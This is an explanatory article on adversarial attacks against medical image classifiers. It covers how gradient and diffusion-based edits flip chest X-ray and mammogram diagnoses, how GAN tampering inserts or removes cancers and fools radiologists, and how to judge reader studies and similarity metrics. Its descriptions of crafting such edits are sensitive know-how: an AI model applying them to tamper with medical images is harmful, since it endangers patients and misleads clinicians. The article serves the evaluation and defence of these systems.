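# Shortcut features in medical image classifiers and how to measure clinician agreement in safety tests

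## How image classifiers and radiologists reach a reading

A medical image classifier is a trained computer model that scores a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, for each finding it covers. Once someone sets a threshold, each score can be turned into a yes or no. Researchers can alter a chest X-ray slightly in a way that changes the classifier's answer but not a radiologist's diagnosis. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make a classifier for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) perform worse than guessing, while the clinician's interpretation stayed the same in 95.9% of cases.

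The classifier and the radiologist use different methods and different information to reach their readings, and much of the argument over such results depends on those differences.

### From pixels to a yes or no

A digital X-ray is a grid of brightness values. The classifier passes these values through successive layers of arithmetic; CheXNet, the example in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), has 121. The last layer produces one number *z* for each finding, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), converts that number to a score between 0 and 1. A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a *z* of 2 gives 0.88 and a *z* of −2 gives 0.12. Someone must check the scores against outcomes before a score of 0.88 can be taken to mean that 88 in 100 such patients have the disease, although papers often call the score a probability.

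Training sets the constants in the arithmetic, called weights. For each of many thousands of training images, a program compares the score with a label (1 if the finding is present, 0 if absent), computes a penalty that grows with the gap between them, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty. The penalty does not take anatomy into account, so the classifier can learn to use any pixel pattern that lowers it, including shortcut features, which predict the label without being evidence of the disease.

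Most networks also receive a much smaller image than the one a radiologist views. In *AlphaRAD* (2026), a model located lung nodules correctly in 39.0% of cases with images 224 pixels wide and in 70.1% with images 518 pixels wide. The network and the radiologist may therefore be working from rather different images even before anyone edits them.

A classifier marks a finding as positive when its score passes a threshold. Pal and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 when they tested for atelectasis alone. When they tested fifteen findings together, they chose a separate threshold for each, picking the value that best balanced missed cases against false alarms on validation images. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, chose thresholds in the same way and then kept them fixed for images from other hospitals. One of their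 classifiers, trained on the Boston dataset MIMIC-CXR, had a sensitivity of 0.744 (the share of images with a finding that it marked positive) and a specificity of 0.784 (the share without the finding that it marked negative), averaged over six labels. On the Stanford dataset CheXpert, the same thresholds gave a sensitivity of 0.936 and a specificity of 0.250, which means that on average it raised a false alarm on three out of four images without the finding.

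The threshold also determines what counts as a flip, which is a change in the yes-or-no answer between two versions of the same image. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop in the score from 0.51 to 0.49 is a flip, but a larger drop from 0.95 to 0.55 is not.

A classifier for one finding returns a single score, while a classifier for many findings returns a score for each. Because the second kind applies the sigmoid to each finding separately, its scores need not add up to 1, and two can be high at once when a patient has both fluid around the lung and a collapsed segment. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) explain in *RoentMod* why developers build one model for many findings. It takes far fewer resources than training a model for each, and related findings can share what the network has learned. But sharing also means that a shortcut can affect several findings. Radiographers tend to image the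 sickest patients lying down, so traces of that position can raise the scores for several diseases together. Anyone running a safety test on such a classifier has to state which finding's flips they count, since an edit aimed at one score may move the others.

Many systems from 2025 and 2026 start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt. *From Adults to Children* (2026) lists vision-language models such as CheXzero, which learn from radiographs paired with their reports, and image-only models such as RAD-DINO. Adaptation can be modest. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) left RAD-DINO's weights unchanged and fitted one logistic regression per finding to the 768 numbers the model produces to summarise an image. Each regression is a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, much like the last layer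 described above. A vision-language model can also work "zero-shot", without training on labels for the task. It compares its summary of the image with its summary of a phrase such as "mild subsegmental atelectasis" and uses the similarity as the score. Other models perform the same task by generating report text, from which a user can take a yes or no.

### Where the training labels come from

Almost no one can afford to have radiologists label several hundred thousand images for research. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 chest radiographs and CheXpert holds 224,316, and both use labels that a program extracted from the written reports. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report that was labelled incorrectly. The patient had a history of lymphoma and a new fever. The radiologist concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," but the labelling program marked the image as positive for pneumonia.

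Language models have since reduced this kind of error. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) reports that rule-based programs could be wrong in up to 10% of labels, and that its language model was 98.1% to 99.0% accurate on reports of upper-limb X-rays. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), researchers ran GPT-5.4 on the reports from a public chest CT dataset, and radiologists reviewed a sample of 97 labels on which it differed from the existing ones. The radiologists agreed with GPT-5.4 on 72 of them.

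Better extraction makes a label match the report more closely, but the report still doesn't describe the image alone. Whoever wrote it knew the patient's history, which affects the choice of words. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labeled 650 chest X-rays without the reports, with a senior colleague settling their disagreements, and then labeled the reports without the images. Of the 165 images that the radiologists marked as showing atelectasis, 123 had a report without a positive label for it. The opposite mismatch occurred with consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), where 93 of the 148 positive reports belonged to images that the radiologists had not marked positive.

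A classifier trained on report labels therefore learns to predict, from the image alone, what someone with more information wrote. The choice of labels also affects which classifier ranks highest. One model ranked first for atelectasis when scored against the report labels but ninth when scored against the image labels.

### AUROC, and what a value below 0.5 means

The usual summary of a classifier's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one (a tie counts as half):

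AUROC = (diseased–healthy pairs in which the diseased image has the higher score) / (all diseased–healthy pairs)

A perfect ranking gives 1 and scores unrelated to the disease give about 0.5. Six invented images are enough to see how it behaves.

| Image | True state | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | diseased | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B | diseased | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | diseased | 0.40 | 0.20 |
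| D | healthy | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| E | healthy | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| F | healthy | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Three diseased and three healthy images make nine pairs. Before the edit, A and B each outscore all three healthy images and C outscores two of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. After the edit, A outscores one healthy image, F, and B and C outscore none, so the AUROC is 1/9, or 0.11.

A classifier that could no longer tell the two groups apart would have scored near 0.5, because chance puts half of the pairs in the right order. A result well below 0.5 means that the classifier's outputs follow the label in the wrong direction. They still contain information about the label, so reversing the ranking would bring the result back to 0.89.

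Editing the images lowered the AUROC of Pal and colleagues' DenseNet-type classifier on atelectasis from 0.7931 to 0.3885. In about 61 out of 100 pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, the healthy image now had the higher score. The ranking reversed because the search for each edit aimed at the opposite of the image's true label, which pushed the scores of diseased images down and those of healthy images up. By contrast, the AUROC of Rafferty and Rajan's MIMIC-CXR classifier fell from 0.879 to 0.501, about the level of random guessing, when they tested it on unedited CheXpert images.

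A reversal does not prove an attack. Fytas and colleagues found values below 0.5 for several zero-shot models on ordinary images, where the similarity scores ran opposite to the label. Small tests can also give values below 0.5 by chance. With three images on each side, chance alone gives a value of 0.11 or less one time in ten.

AUROC also doesn't measure how many answers flip. With the threshold at 0.5, only A, B and E flip in the table, while C and D are wrong both before and after. AUROC can fall sharply without any flips if no score crosses the threshold, so a test of whether answers change has to report the flips.

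### How a radiologist reads

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, point out that radiologists look for known signs, each linked to the disease for a physiological reason. An enlarged heart shows in the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Fluid in the lungs from a failing heart shows in the blood vessels, which widen towards the top of the lungs as pressure backs up. On a mammogram, some cancers appear as microcalcifications, white specks of calcium so small that the radiologist often has to zoom in a long way to see them. Others appear as thin straight lines where a lesion pulls on the surrounding tissue.

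The radiologist also compares the images in a screening mammogram, which has at least four, two views of each breast. Makino and colleagues tested two classifiers that each imitate part of how a radiologist reads. One zooms in on suspicious regions but handles one image at a time, and the other handles all the views together but cannot zoom.

Textbooks recommend inspecting anatomical areas in a fixed order, which Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues call systematic viewing in *Systematic viewing in radiology* (2015). It is less clear whether experts work this way. *Influence of radiology expertise on the perception of nonmedical images* (2017) describes a quick overall impression, often enough for a diagnosis, followed by detailed analysis in harder cases. It also cites earlier work in which the taught method had little to do with what experts did. However, a 2016 review of eye-tracking studies,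 *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, includes one study in which experts searched normal chest X-rays more systematically than novices. According to the 2019 review *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, experts generally fixate on abnormalities faster and make fewer fixations in total.

Radiologists base much of a reading on information outside the image. The radiologist who wrote the lymphoma report had a frontal and a side view, knew about the lymphoma and the fever, and had earlier X-rays for comparison. The report describes the contours of the central chest as abnormal but "unchanged", a judgement that requires an earlier image. Editing one of the current images would not have changed the history or the earlier X-rays. A reader study that shows clinicians a single image without this information therefore measures something narrower than clinical practice.

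Radiologists differ from one another, and the same radiologist may read the same image differently some weeks later. Many of the disagreements in Fytas and colleagues' study arose because the readers had no clinical history. For example, one reader would choose the broad term "lung opacity" for a shadow that another called consolidation. If a clinician changes an answer after an image is edited, the edit may not be the cause.

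### The reference standard

A study needs a reference standard to judge whether a reading is right or wrong. This standard is the evidence the study treats as the truth about a case, and it may be a biopsy, the patient's later course or an expert panel's verdict. These types of evidence are not equally reliable.

A biopsy is stronger evidence than a panel's reading because a pathologist examines tissue rather than the image, and the result can contradict everyone who read the X-ray. A panel usually reads the same image that the classifier received. Adding members reduces the effect of lapses in attention and odd judgements, but it cannot supply information that the image lacks. Makino and colleagues' mammography data include "mammographically occult" lesions, which do not show on the mammogram, so a panel working from the mammograms could unanimously call such a breast healthy and be wrong.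 Panel members may also share habits in how they name findings and how cautious they are, particularly if they trained or worked together. All the radiologists who labelled images for Fytas and colleagues came from one institution.

Biopsy results are also incomplete, because doctors take tissue only where they suspect something. Of the 1,440 breasts in Makino and colleagues' reader study, 62 were malignant, 356 were benign, and 1,022 had no biopsy. Doctors wouldn't take tissue to confirm atelectasis, so chest X-ray studies often have to rely on a panel of radiologists or on report labels. When they do, a classifier's "error" is a disagreement with radiologists, and clinicians who read in the same style as the panel have an advantage.

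An edit to an image may change the classifier's answer but not the clinician's. Researchers can study why the classifier's answer changed by examining its calculations, without involving a clinician. The change may not show which features the classifier normally uses, because an edit found by deliberate search may exploit a weakness that ordinary images never trigger. Clinicians' readings vary even without edits, so the value of an unchanged reading as evidence depends on how many clinicians took part, what they saw, and how often they would have changed their readings of an unedited image.

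## When an edit counts as invisible or clinically irrelevant

Adversarial edits are image changes that researchers search for because they alter a classifier's answer. Papers on these edits often call the edited images "imperceptible", "realistic" or "clinically plausible". These words cover five different claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
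| The edit is numerically small | Calculate the distance between the two versions from their pixel values | The distance stays under a stated limit |
| The edit is imperceptible | Show viewers both versions side by side and ask which one is edited | Viewers are right about half the time |
| The edit goes unnoticed in ordinary reading | Give radiologists a normal reading task and record any remarks about the image | Remarks are no more common than for unedited images |
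| The image looks plausible | Ask radiologists whether each image is real or fake | Radiologists do no better than guessing |
| The diagnosis is preserved | Have clinicians diagnose both versions without knowing which is which | Diagnoses change no more often than between two readings of the same unedited image |

Only the last claim bears directly on divergence, where an edit changes the classifier's answer but not the clinician's. The other four tests don't rule out that the edit would have changed the clinician's answer too.

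### Small edits and imperceptible edits

Researchers usually measure the size of an edit as either the largest change to any single pixel or the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an X-ray 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with 256 grey levels, brightening each of the 50,176 pixels by one level gives a Euclidean distance of √50,176, or 224. Brightening only a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 22.4 levels gives the same distance, because √(100 × 22.4²) is also 224. A viewer would be unlikely to see the first change. If the X-ray covers 40 cm, the patch is about 18 mm across, and a radiologist could take it for a lung nodule.

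A limit on the largest change to any pixel would distinguish these two edits, but it doesn't guarantee that an edit is invisible. Small changes that brighten one pixel and darken the next can look like grain over a smooth area. Pal and colleagues compared their edits with those of FGSM and PGD, two established methods that keep the change to each pixel within a numerical limit. They describe conspicuous noise across the whole X-ray after FGSM and a weaker but still visible pattern after PGD. They do not give the limits they used.

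To test whether an edit is imperceptible, researchers have to show viewers both versions and ask which one was edited. Viewers who are only guessing will be right about 50% of the time. The number of trials matters, because 50 correct answers out of 100 are still compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 60%. The result also applies only to the viewers and screens in the test. A radiologist who can zoom in and adjust the contrast may see an edit that a student misses when looking at a small copy on a laptop.

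Pal and colleagues did not run such a test. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, had suitable image pairs for one. They showed five radiologists 100 pairs of original and edited mammograms side by side, each with a third image of the difference. But they used the pairs to train the radiologists and didn't ask them to tell the versions apart.

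If a radiologist cannot find an edit with the original alongside, the same radiologist using the same screen should also miss it without the original. The radiologist may still call the image suspicious for other reasons. In another part of their study, Zhou and colleagues gave radiologists 100 unaltered mammograms without saying whether they were real. The least experienced radiologist called 53% of them real and 45% fake, and was unsure about 2%. Calling an edited image suspicious is therefore weak evidence that a radiologist saw the edit, unless the researchers know how often the same radiologist says this about unedited images.

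### Unnoticed images and plausible images

Tordjman and colleagues' study, published in *Radiology* in March 2026, measured both unprompted detection and real-or-fake judgement. Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints the abstract. Seventeen radiologists from six countries, who did not know the study's purpose, diagnosed 154 X-rays and rated their quality. OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated half of the X-rays, and the rest were real. Seven radiologists (41%) reported that the set contained AI-generated images. *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) reports that the researchers had asked whether anything seemed unusual, which is more prompting than radiologists get in ordinary work.

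The 41% is a share of radiologists. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* misreports it as a share of images, stating that the radiologists "identified only 41% of synthetic images without prompting", which the study did not measure. The 41% is also imprecise because the study had only 17 readers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 64%.

The researchers then told the radiologists that some of the images were synthetic and asked them to sort the real from the fake. Average accuracy was 75% (confidence interval 68% to 81%), compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the radiologists had not flagged the synthetic images during the ordinary reading, but as a group they could often identify them when looking for them, so an image can go unnoticed without being fully plausible.

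Radiologists averaged 70% accuracy on a further 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by RoentGen. The 264 images usually quoted for the study include both sets, so the 75% applies to only 154 of them. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the press release from the journal's publisher, gives a range of 58% to 92% for individual radiologists on the GPT-4o images and reports no correlation between accuracy and years of experience. All these figures depend on the generator. The radiologists read the images between April and August 2025. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since run a reader study on images from two newer models, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*.

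Real-or-fake results can mislead when a paper reports only the share of fakes that readers caught. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists judged real and synthetic brain scans. One of them recognised only 13 of 75 synthetic scans, but also called 15 of 75 real scans synthetic. This reader could not tell the two kinds apart and tended to answer "real", so the first figure alone would overstate the generator's success.

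The *Radiology* study tested only plausibility. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both the real and the synthetic X-rays, so the synthetic ones contained signs that a radiologist could read. However, the generators produced entirely new images rather than editing patients' X-rays, so there was no earlier diagnosis to preserve. The researchers also did not test a disease classifier on the images. In an earlier study, *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, five radiologists judged whether chest X-rays were real or artificial and, in separate tasks, sorted real and generated ones by diagnosis.

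### Plausible edits that change the diagnosis

An edit can look entirely real and still change what a radiologist should conclude from the image. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes a program that adds lung cancers to CT scans or removes them. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Three radiologists diagnosed a mix of 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. They found malignant cancer in 99% of the cases where the program had added it, and called the patient healthy in 94% of the cases where the program had removed it.

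*Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) adds that the radiologists, even after learning of the tampering, misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with an added cancer and 87% of those with a cancer removed. Removals may have been harder to catch because they left no suspicious lesion to examine. An AI screening model misdiagnosed all the patients whose scans were altered. Because the edits mostly changed the radiologists' and the model's answers together, an experiment of this kind produces very few cases where the two diverge, however convincing the images are.

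Zhou and colleagues ran a similar study on mammograms but asked the radiologists a different question. Their data came from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They trained a classifier to separate cancer from no cancer, and two GANs to insert cancerous tissue into healthy images and remove it from diseased ones. On 438 unedited test images the classifier had an AUROC of 0.82.

Zhou and colleagues counted how often an edit changed the classifier's answer, using only the 363 images it had classified correctly before editing. After the GAN removed cancerous tissue from the 44 cancer images, the classifier labelled 42 of them negative (95.5%). After the GAN inserted cancerous tissue into the 319 negative images, it labelled 209 of them positive (65.5%). The combined rate, 251 of 363 (69.1%), hides the large difference between removal and insertion. It is close to the insertion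 rate because most of the images were originally negative.

A classifier reads the image, so if an edit has successfully erased a cancer from it, "negative" is the correct reading. Zhou and colleagues describe the classifier as fooled in these cases, which is true in the sense that the patient still has the cancer. The biopsy result remains true of the patient, but it is no longer a suitable reference standard for the edited image.

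The AUROC depends heavily on whether an edited image keeps its original label. Zhou and colleagues gave each edited image the label that the edit was meant to create, and the classifier had an AUROC of 0.94. Scored against the original labels, the same outputs would have an AUROC of 0.06. That is far below the 0.3885 that Pal and colleagues obtained on atelectasis, but it doesn't mean that Zhou's classifier was less reliable, because it may have responded to exactly the tissue that a radiologist would look for.

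All five radiologists in the study specialised in breast imaging. For each image, they could answer "real", "not real" or "unsure". The table gives their results on a set of 436 images, half of them edited, and their overall accuracy on a new set of 440 after they studied the 100 training pairs.

| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Edited images identified as fake | Real images identified as real | Overall accuracy before training | Overall accuracy after training |
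|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 94% | 61% | 58% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 58% | 57% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 61% | 53% | 46% |

The range usually quoted from this study, 29% to 71%, comes from the first column of results. Reader 1 was slightly more accurate overall than Reader 2, who looks much better in that column but failed to recognise about a third of the real mammograms. Reader 5 was close to guessing. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped four of the five readers recognise edited images with little or no drawback, but only Reader 3's overall accuracy improved. After training, Reader 2 caught 65% of the edited images, up from 51%, but recognised only 49% of the real ones.

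None of these figures measures divergence, because the radiologists did not give a diagnosis. Suppose an edit erased a cancer and the classifier changed its answer to "negative". A radiologist who missed the tampering would probably have agreed with the classifier and called the breast healthy, as the radiologists in *CT-GAN* usually called their patients healthy. A radiologist who noticed it might have declined to diagnose the image. The answer "this is a real mammogram" could come from someone who would now see no cancer and so agree with the classifier, or from someone who disagreed because the edit had failed to remove the cancer and they still saw it. Zhou and colleagues leave the effect on radiologists' diagnoses to future work.

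Attack success rates have the same weakness when the edit changes the disease. In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) altered the findings in written X-ray reports and used an image generator to produce a new chest X-ray from each altered report. Seven classifiers failed 47.3% of the time on average when the altered reports described the same disease by different signs. The failure rate rose to 88.2% when the altered reports included signs of a second disease.

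When a second disease was added to an image, a classifier passed only if its two highest scores were for the original label and the added disease. As the paper describes the rule, it also applied to X-rays that were originally healthy, which made up 1,620 of the 3,590 in the test set. If signs of pneumonia were added to a healthy chest X-ray, the classifier would have to rank "healthy" and "pneumonia" as its top two labels. A classifier that ranked pneumonia first and another disease second would fail, even though it had found the added disease. The 47.3% comes closer to measuring changes that preserve the diagnosis, but the paper doesn't report that a radiologist checked whether the generated images showed the diseases in the reports.

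### What SSIM, LPIPS and FID measure

Reader studies are slow and expensive, so most papers on adversarial edits also give automatic similarity scores. Pal and colleagues report three such scores, averaged over their single-disease and multi-disease experiments. The Carlini–Wagner method in the table is another established way to change pixels directly.

| Method | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | FID (lower is closer) |
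|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.516 | 0.805 | 145.55 |
| PGD | 0.812 | 0.608 | 86.24 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.849 | 0.240 | 62.58 |
| Diffusion model | 0.908 | 0.167 | 51.23 |

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two versions of an image through small windows. For each window, a program calculates

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness in the two versions, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances (how much the brightness varies within the window), σ₁₂ is the covariance (how far the two versions vary together), and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The program then averages over all the windows, and identical images score 1.

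SSIM is a poor guide to diagnosis because it averages scores across windows. Suppose an edit erases a lung nodule that takes up 1% of the windows and leaves the rest of the image untouched. If the affected windows score 0.2, the SSIM for the whole image is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 1, or 0.992. This is well above the 0.908 of the diffusion edits, even though the edit removed what the radiologist needed to see.

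LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes the original and edited images through a neural network trained on ordinary photographs and measures how far the network's internal values differ. Those differences are weighted to match people's judgements of which photo patches look more alike. LPIPS therefore follows human vision more closely than a pixel distance does, but the judgements were about everyday pictures. Two mammograms can score as similar even when only one has a small cluster of microcalcifications.

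FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two whole collections of images. A network trained on photographs reduces each image to a list of numbers, and a program then compares the averages (μ) and covariance matrices (Σ) of those numbers in the two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula does not compare each edited image with its own original. If a hospital assigned every patient someone else's X-ray, the FID between the correct set and the mixed-up set would be 0, even though many of the diagnoses would be wrong. FID also tends to be higher in small samples, and Pal and colleagues do not say how many images they used.

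Pal and colleagues' search also favoured edits with good similarity scores. It kept the successful edit with the smallest squared pixel difference from the original. In the multi-disease experiment, it also penalised edits that changed the internal values of a network trained on photographs, which is close to what LPIPS measures. The scores are still correct, but Pal and colleagues state that the three measures cannot establish that diagnostic content is preserved, which only a clinician's reading can do.

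### Chest X-rays edited through a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise back into a picture, usually guided by a text description. Pal and colleagues used one to reconstruct each X-ray instead of adding a pattern to it directly. They adjusted the numbers that represent the text description until the reconstruction changed the classifier's answer, and kept the generator and the classifier fixed. They aimed to limit the search to images that look like X-rays, whereas a search over individual pixels can produce visible grain.

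They tested three network designs, DenseNet, ResNet and EfficientNet, first on atelectasis alone and then on fifteen findings together.

| Task and network | Unedited | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
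| Fifteen findings, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| Fifteen findings, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
| Fifteen findings, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

The diffusion edits gave the lowest AUROC in every row, but it is less certain how much stronger they are than the other methods. PGD applies the FGSM step repeatedly, and Rafferty and colleagues describe it as one of the strongest attacks of its type. Yet here it lowered AUROC less than FGSM did in three of the six comparisons, so Pal and colleagues may not have run the older methods at full strength.

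They also tried four defences on the EfficientNet classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.444 on fifteen findings without them. Blurring the images raised it to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. Both treatments remove fine grain, so they have little effect on an edit that is a smooth reconstruction, although they hardly helped against FGSM either. Adversarial training, which retrains the classifier with edited images included, raised the AUROC to 0.494 with 50% edited images and to 0.536 with 75%. The best result recovered about a quarter of the loss and was only a little better than chance.

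During this retraining, each edited image kept its original's label. This makes sense only if the disease is still visible, so the clinician's interpretation matters here too. That interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the single-disease images and 73.8% of the multi-disease images. The 73.8% figure appears only in the abstract, and the results section reports the 95.9% without identifying it as the single-disease result.

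The paper refers to "the clinician's diagnostic interpretation", which suggests a single reader. Its stated limitations include the need for several radiologists and a formal analysis of their agreement. It doesn't report how many images the clinician read, whether the clinician knew which were edited, or what counted as an unchanged interpretation. The smallest sample that can give 95.9% is 49 images with 47 interpretations unchanged, and the 95% confidence interval would then be about 86% to 99%. With 490 images, it would be 94% to 97%.

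The paper also does not report a control in which the diffusion model reconstructs the X-rays without searching for a wrong answer. Reconstruction alone can smooth away fine detail, which may account for some of the fall in AUROC. A clinician's second readings of these reconstructions would also show how much of the 4.1% and 26.2% of changed interpretations is ordinary variation.

The meaning of the 73.8% depends on what "unchanged" refers to. If it refers to the main diagnosis, then the edits, or the reader's inconsistency, changed that diagnosis for more than one image in four, and the classifier may have been right to change its answer on some of them. The search rewarded any edit that made the classifier miss the diseases present, which could include edits that made the diseases harder to see.

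But "unchanged" may also mean that the clinician gave the same answer on all fifteen findings, which is much harder to achieve. If the clinician repeated each answer 98% of the time and the findings were independent, all fifteen would match in 0.98¹⁵, or 73.9%, of the images. The fall from 95.9% to 73.8% might then come largely from counting more findings. In either case, the abstract's description of the images as visually and clinically plausible does not establish that the edits preserved the findings in the multi-disease experiment. Showing that would require comparing, for each finding, how often the clinician changed answers after the edit with how often the same clinician changes answers on unedited X-rays.

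Even a well-measured rate of unchanged readings would not show how often the clinician and the classifier diverged. Pal and colleagues count an edit as successful when the classifier's answer is wrong afterwards, whether or not it was right before, so a successful edit may not have changed the answer. It is also unclear whether the clinician saw only successful edits. The AUROC values must include failed edits, at least for atelectasis. If they covered only successful ones, every diseased image would score at or below the threshold and every healthy image above it, and the AUROC would be 0.

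To count divergences, where the classifier's answer flips but the clinician's reading stays the same, researchers need both answers for each image. Suppose a classifier flips on 70 of 100 edited images and a clinician's reading changes on 26. If all 26 are among the 70 images where the classifier flipped, there are 44 divergences. If all 26 are among the other 30 images, there are 70 divergences.

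## How a small edit changes a classifier's answer

A classifier combines the values of tens of thousands of pixels into one score. If someone brightens or darkens each pixel according to its effect on that score, many changes too small to see can add up and change the classifier's answer. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, whose single layer computes a weighted sum of the pixel values.

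### The linear case

A linear classifier multiplies the brightness *x* of each pixel by a weight *w*, adds the products and adds a constant *b*:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The result *z* is the log-odds of the score *p*, or ln[p/(1 − p)], and the sigmoid converts it back to *p*. Suppose an edit may change each pixel by at most *e*. Brightening a pixel by *e* raises *z* if the pixel's weight is positive, and darkening it by *e* raises *z* if the weight is negative. With the right choice at every pixel, each one adds *e* times the absolute value of its weight, so the largest possible change is

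Δz = e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Suppose an X-ray has 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If *e* is 1/255, or one step on a scale of 256 grey levels, the 50,176 pixels together can move the log-odds by 50,176 × 0.01/255, or 1.97. For an X-ray with a score of 0.20, the edit raises the log-odds from −1.39 to 0.58, which gives a score of 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer changes from no to yes, although no pixel has changed by more than one grey level.

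If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel becomes brighter or darker, most of the contributions cancel. The typical change in the log-odds (its standard deviation) is 0.01 × √50,176/255, or about 0.009, which moves the score from 0.200 to about 0.201. Both edits change every pixel by one grey level, so they are the same Euclidean distance from the original. The aligned edit has 224 times the effect on the log-odds solely because of its direction.

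Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, ran a similar comparison on trained deep networks. They made an adversarial edit for each image, then moved its pixel changes to random positions, which kept the size of every change but destroyed the pattern. With changes of up to about two and a half grey levels, the edits lowered the average AUROC on chest X-rays from 0.75 to 0.57, while the shuffled versions left it at 0.75. On images of lymph node tissue, the edits lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.56, and the shuffled versions had no effect. Shuffled edits lowered the AUROC only when the changes were larger. At three times that limit, one shuffled set lowered the AUROC on retinal photographs from 0.86 to 0.73, while the unshuffled edits lowered it to 0.33.

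Multiplying all the weights by ten would raise the maximum shift from 1.97 to 19.7, but it would also spread the log-odds of unedited images ten times as widely, so the classifier's answers would not necessarily become easier to flip. A sum over many pixels therefore does not fully explain adversarial edits. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, trace this linear explanation to a 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. They point out that that paper's argument is informal, and that later work found such sums neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial edits to exist.

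### From weights to gradients

Although a deep network has no single weight for each pixel, a program can calculate how fast the score for a particular image would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these rates is called the gradient. To search for an edit, the program uses the gradient to change the image while keeping the network's weights fixed. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights instead.

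In a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every image. In a deep network, it differs between images and changes as an image is edited, so it reliably predicts the effect of only very small changes. FGSM takes one step in the direction the gradient gives, while PGD takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) compared the two methods on three classifiers, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

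| Images and finding | Unedited | One step (FGSM) | Repeated steps (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, diabetic eye disease | 91.03% | 1.15% | 0.00% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 93.99% | 1.90% | 0.00% |
| Skin photographs, melanoma | 87.62% | 29.98% | 0.43% |

The repeated steps made the greatest difference on skin photographs, where a single step left almost a third of the answers correct. Ma and colleagues scaled their pixel values to between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as in the linear example. If their limit applies on that scale, it equals half a grey level in a file with 256 levels, which could not store so small a change. Many medical files hold more levels.

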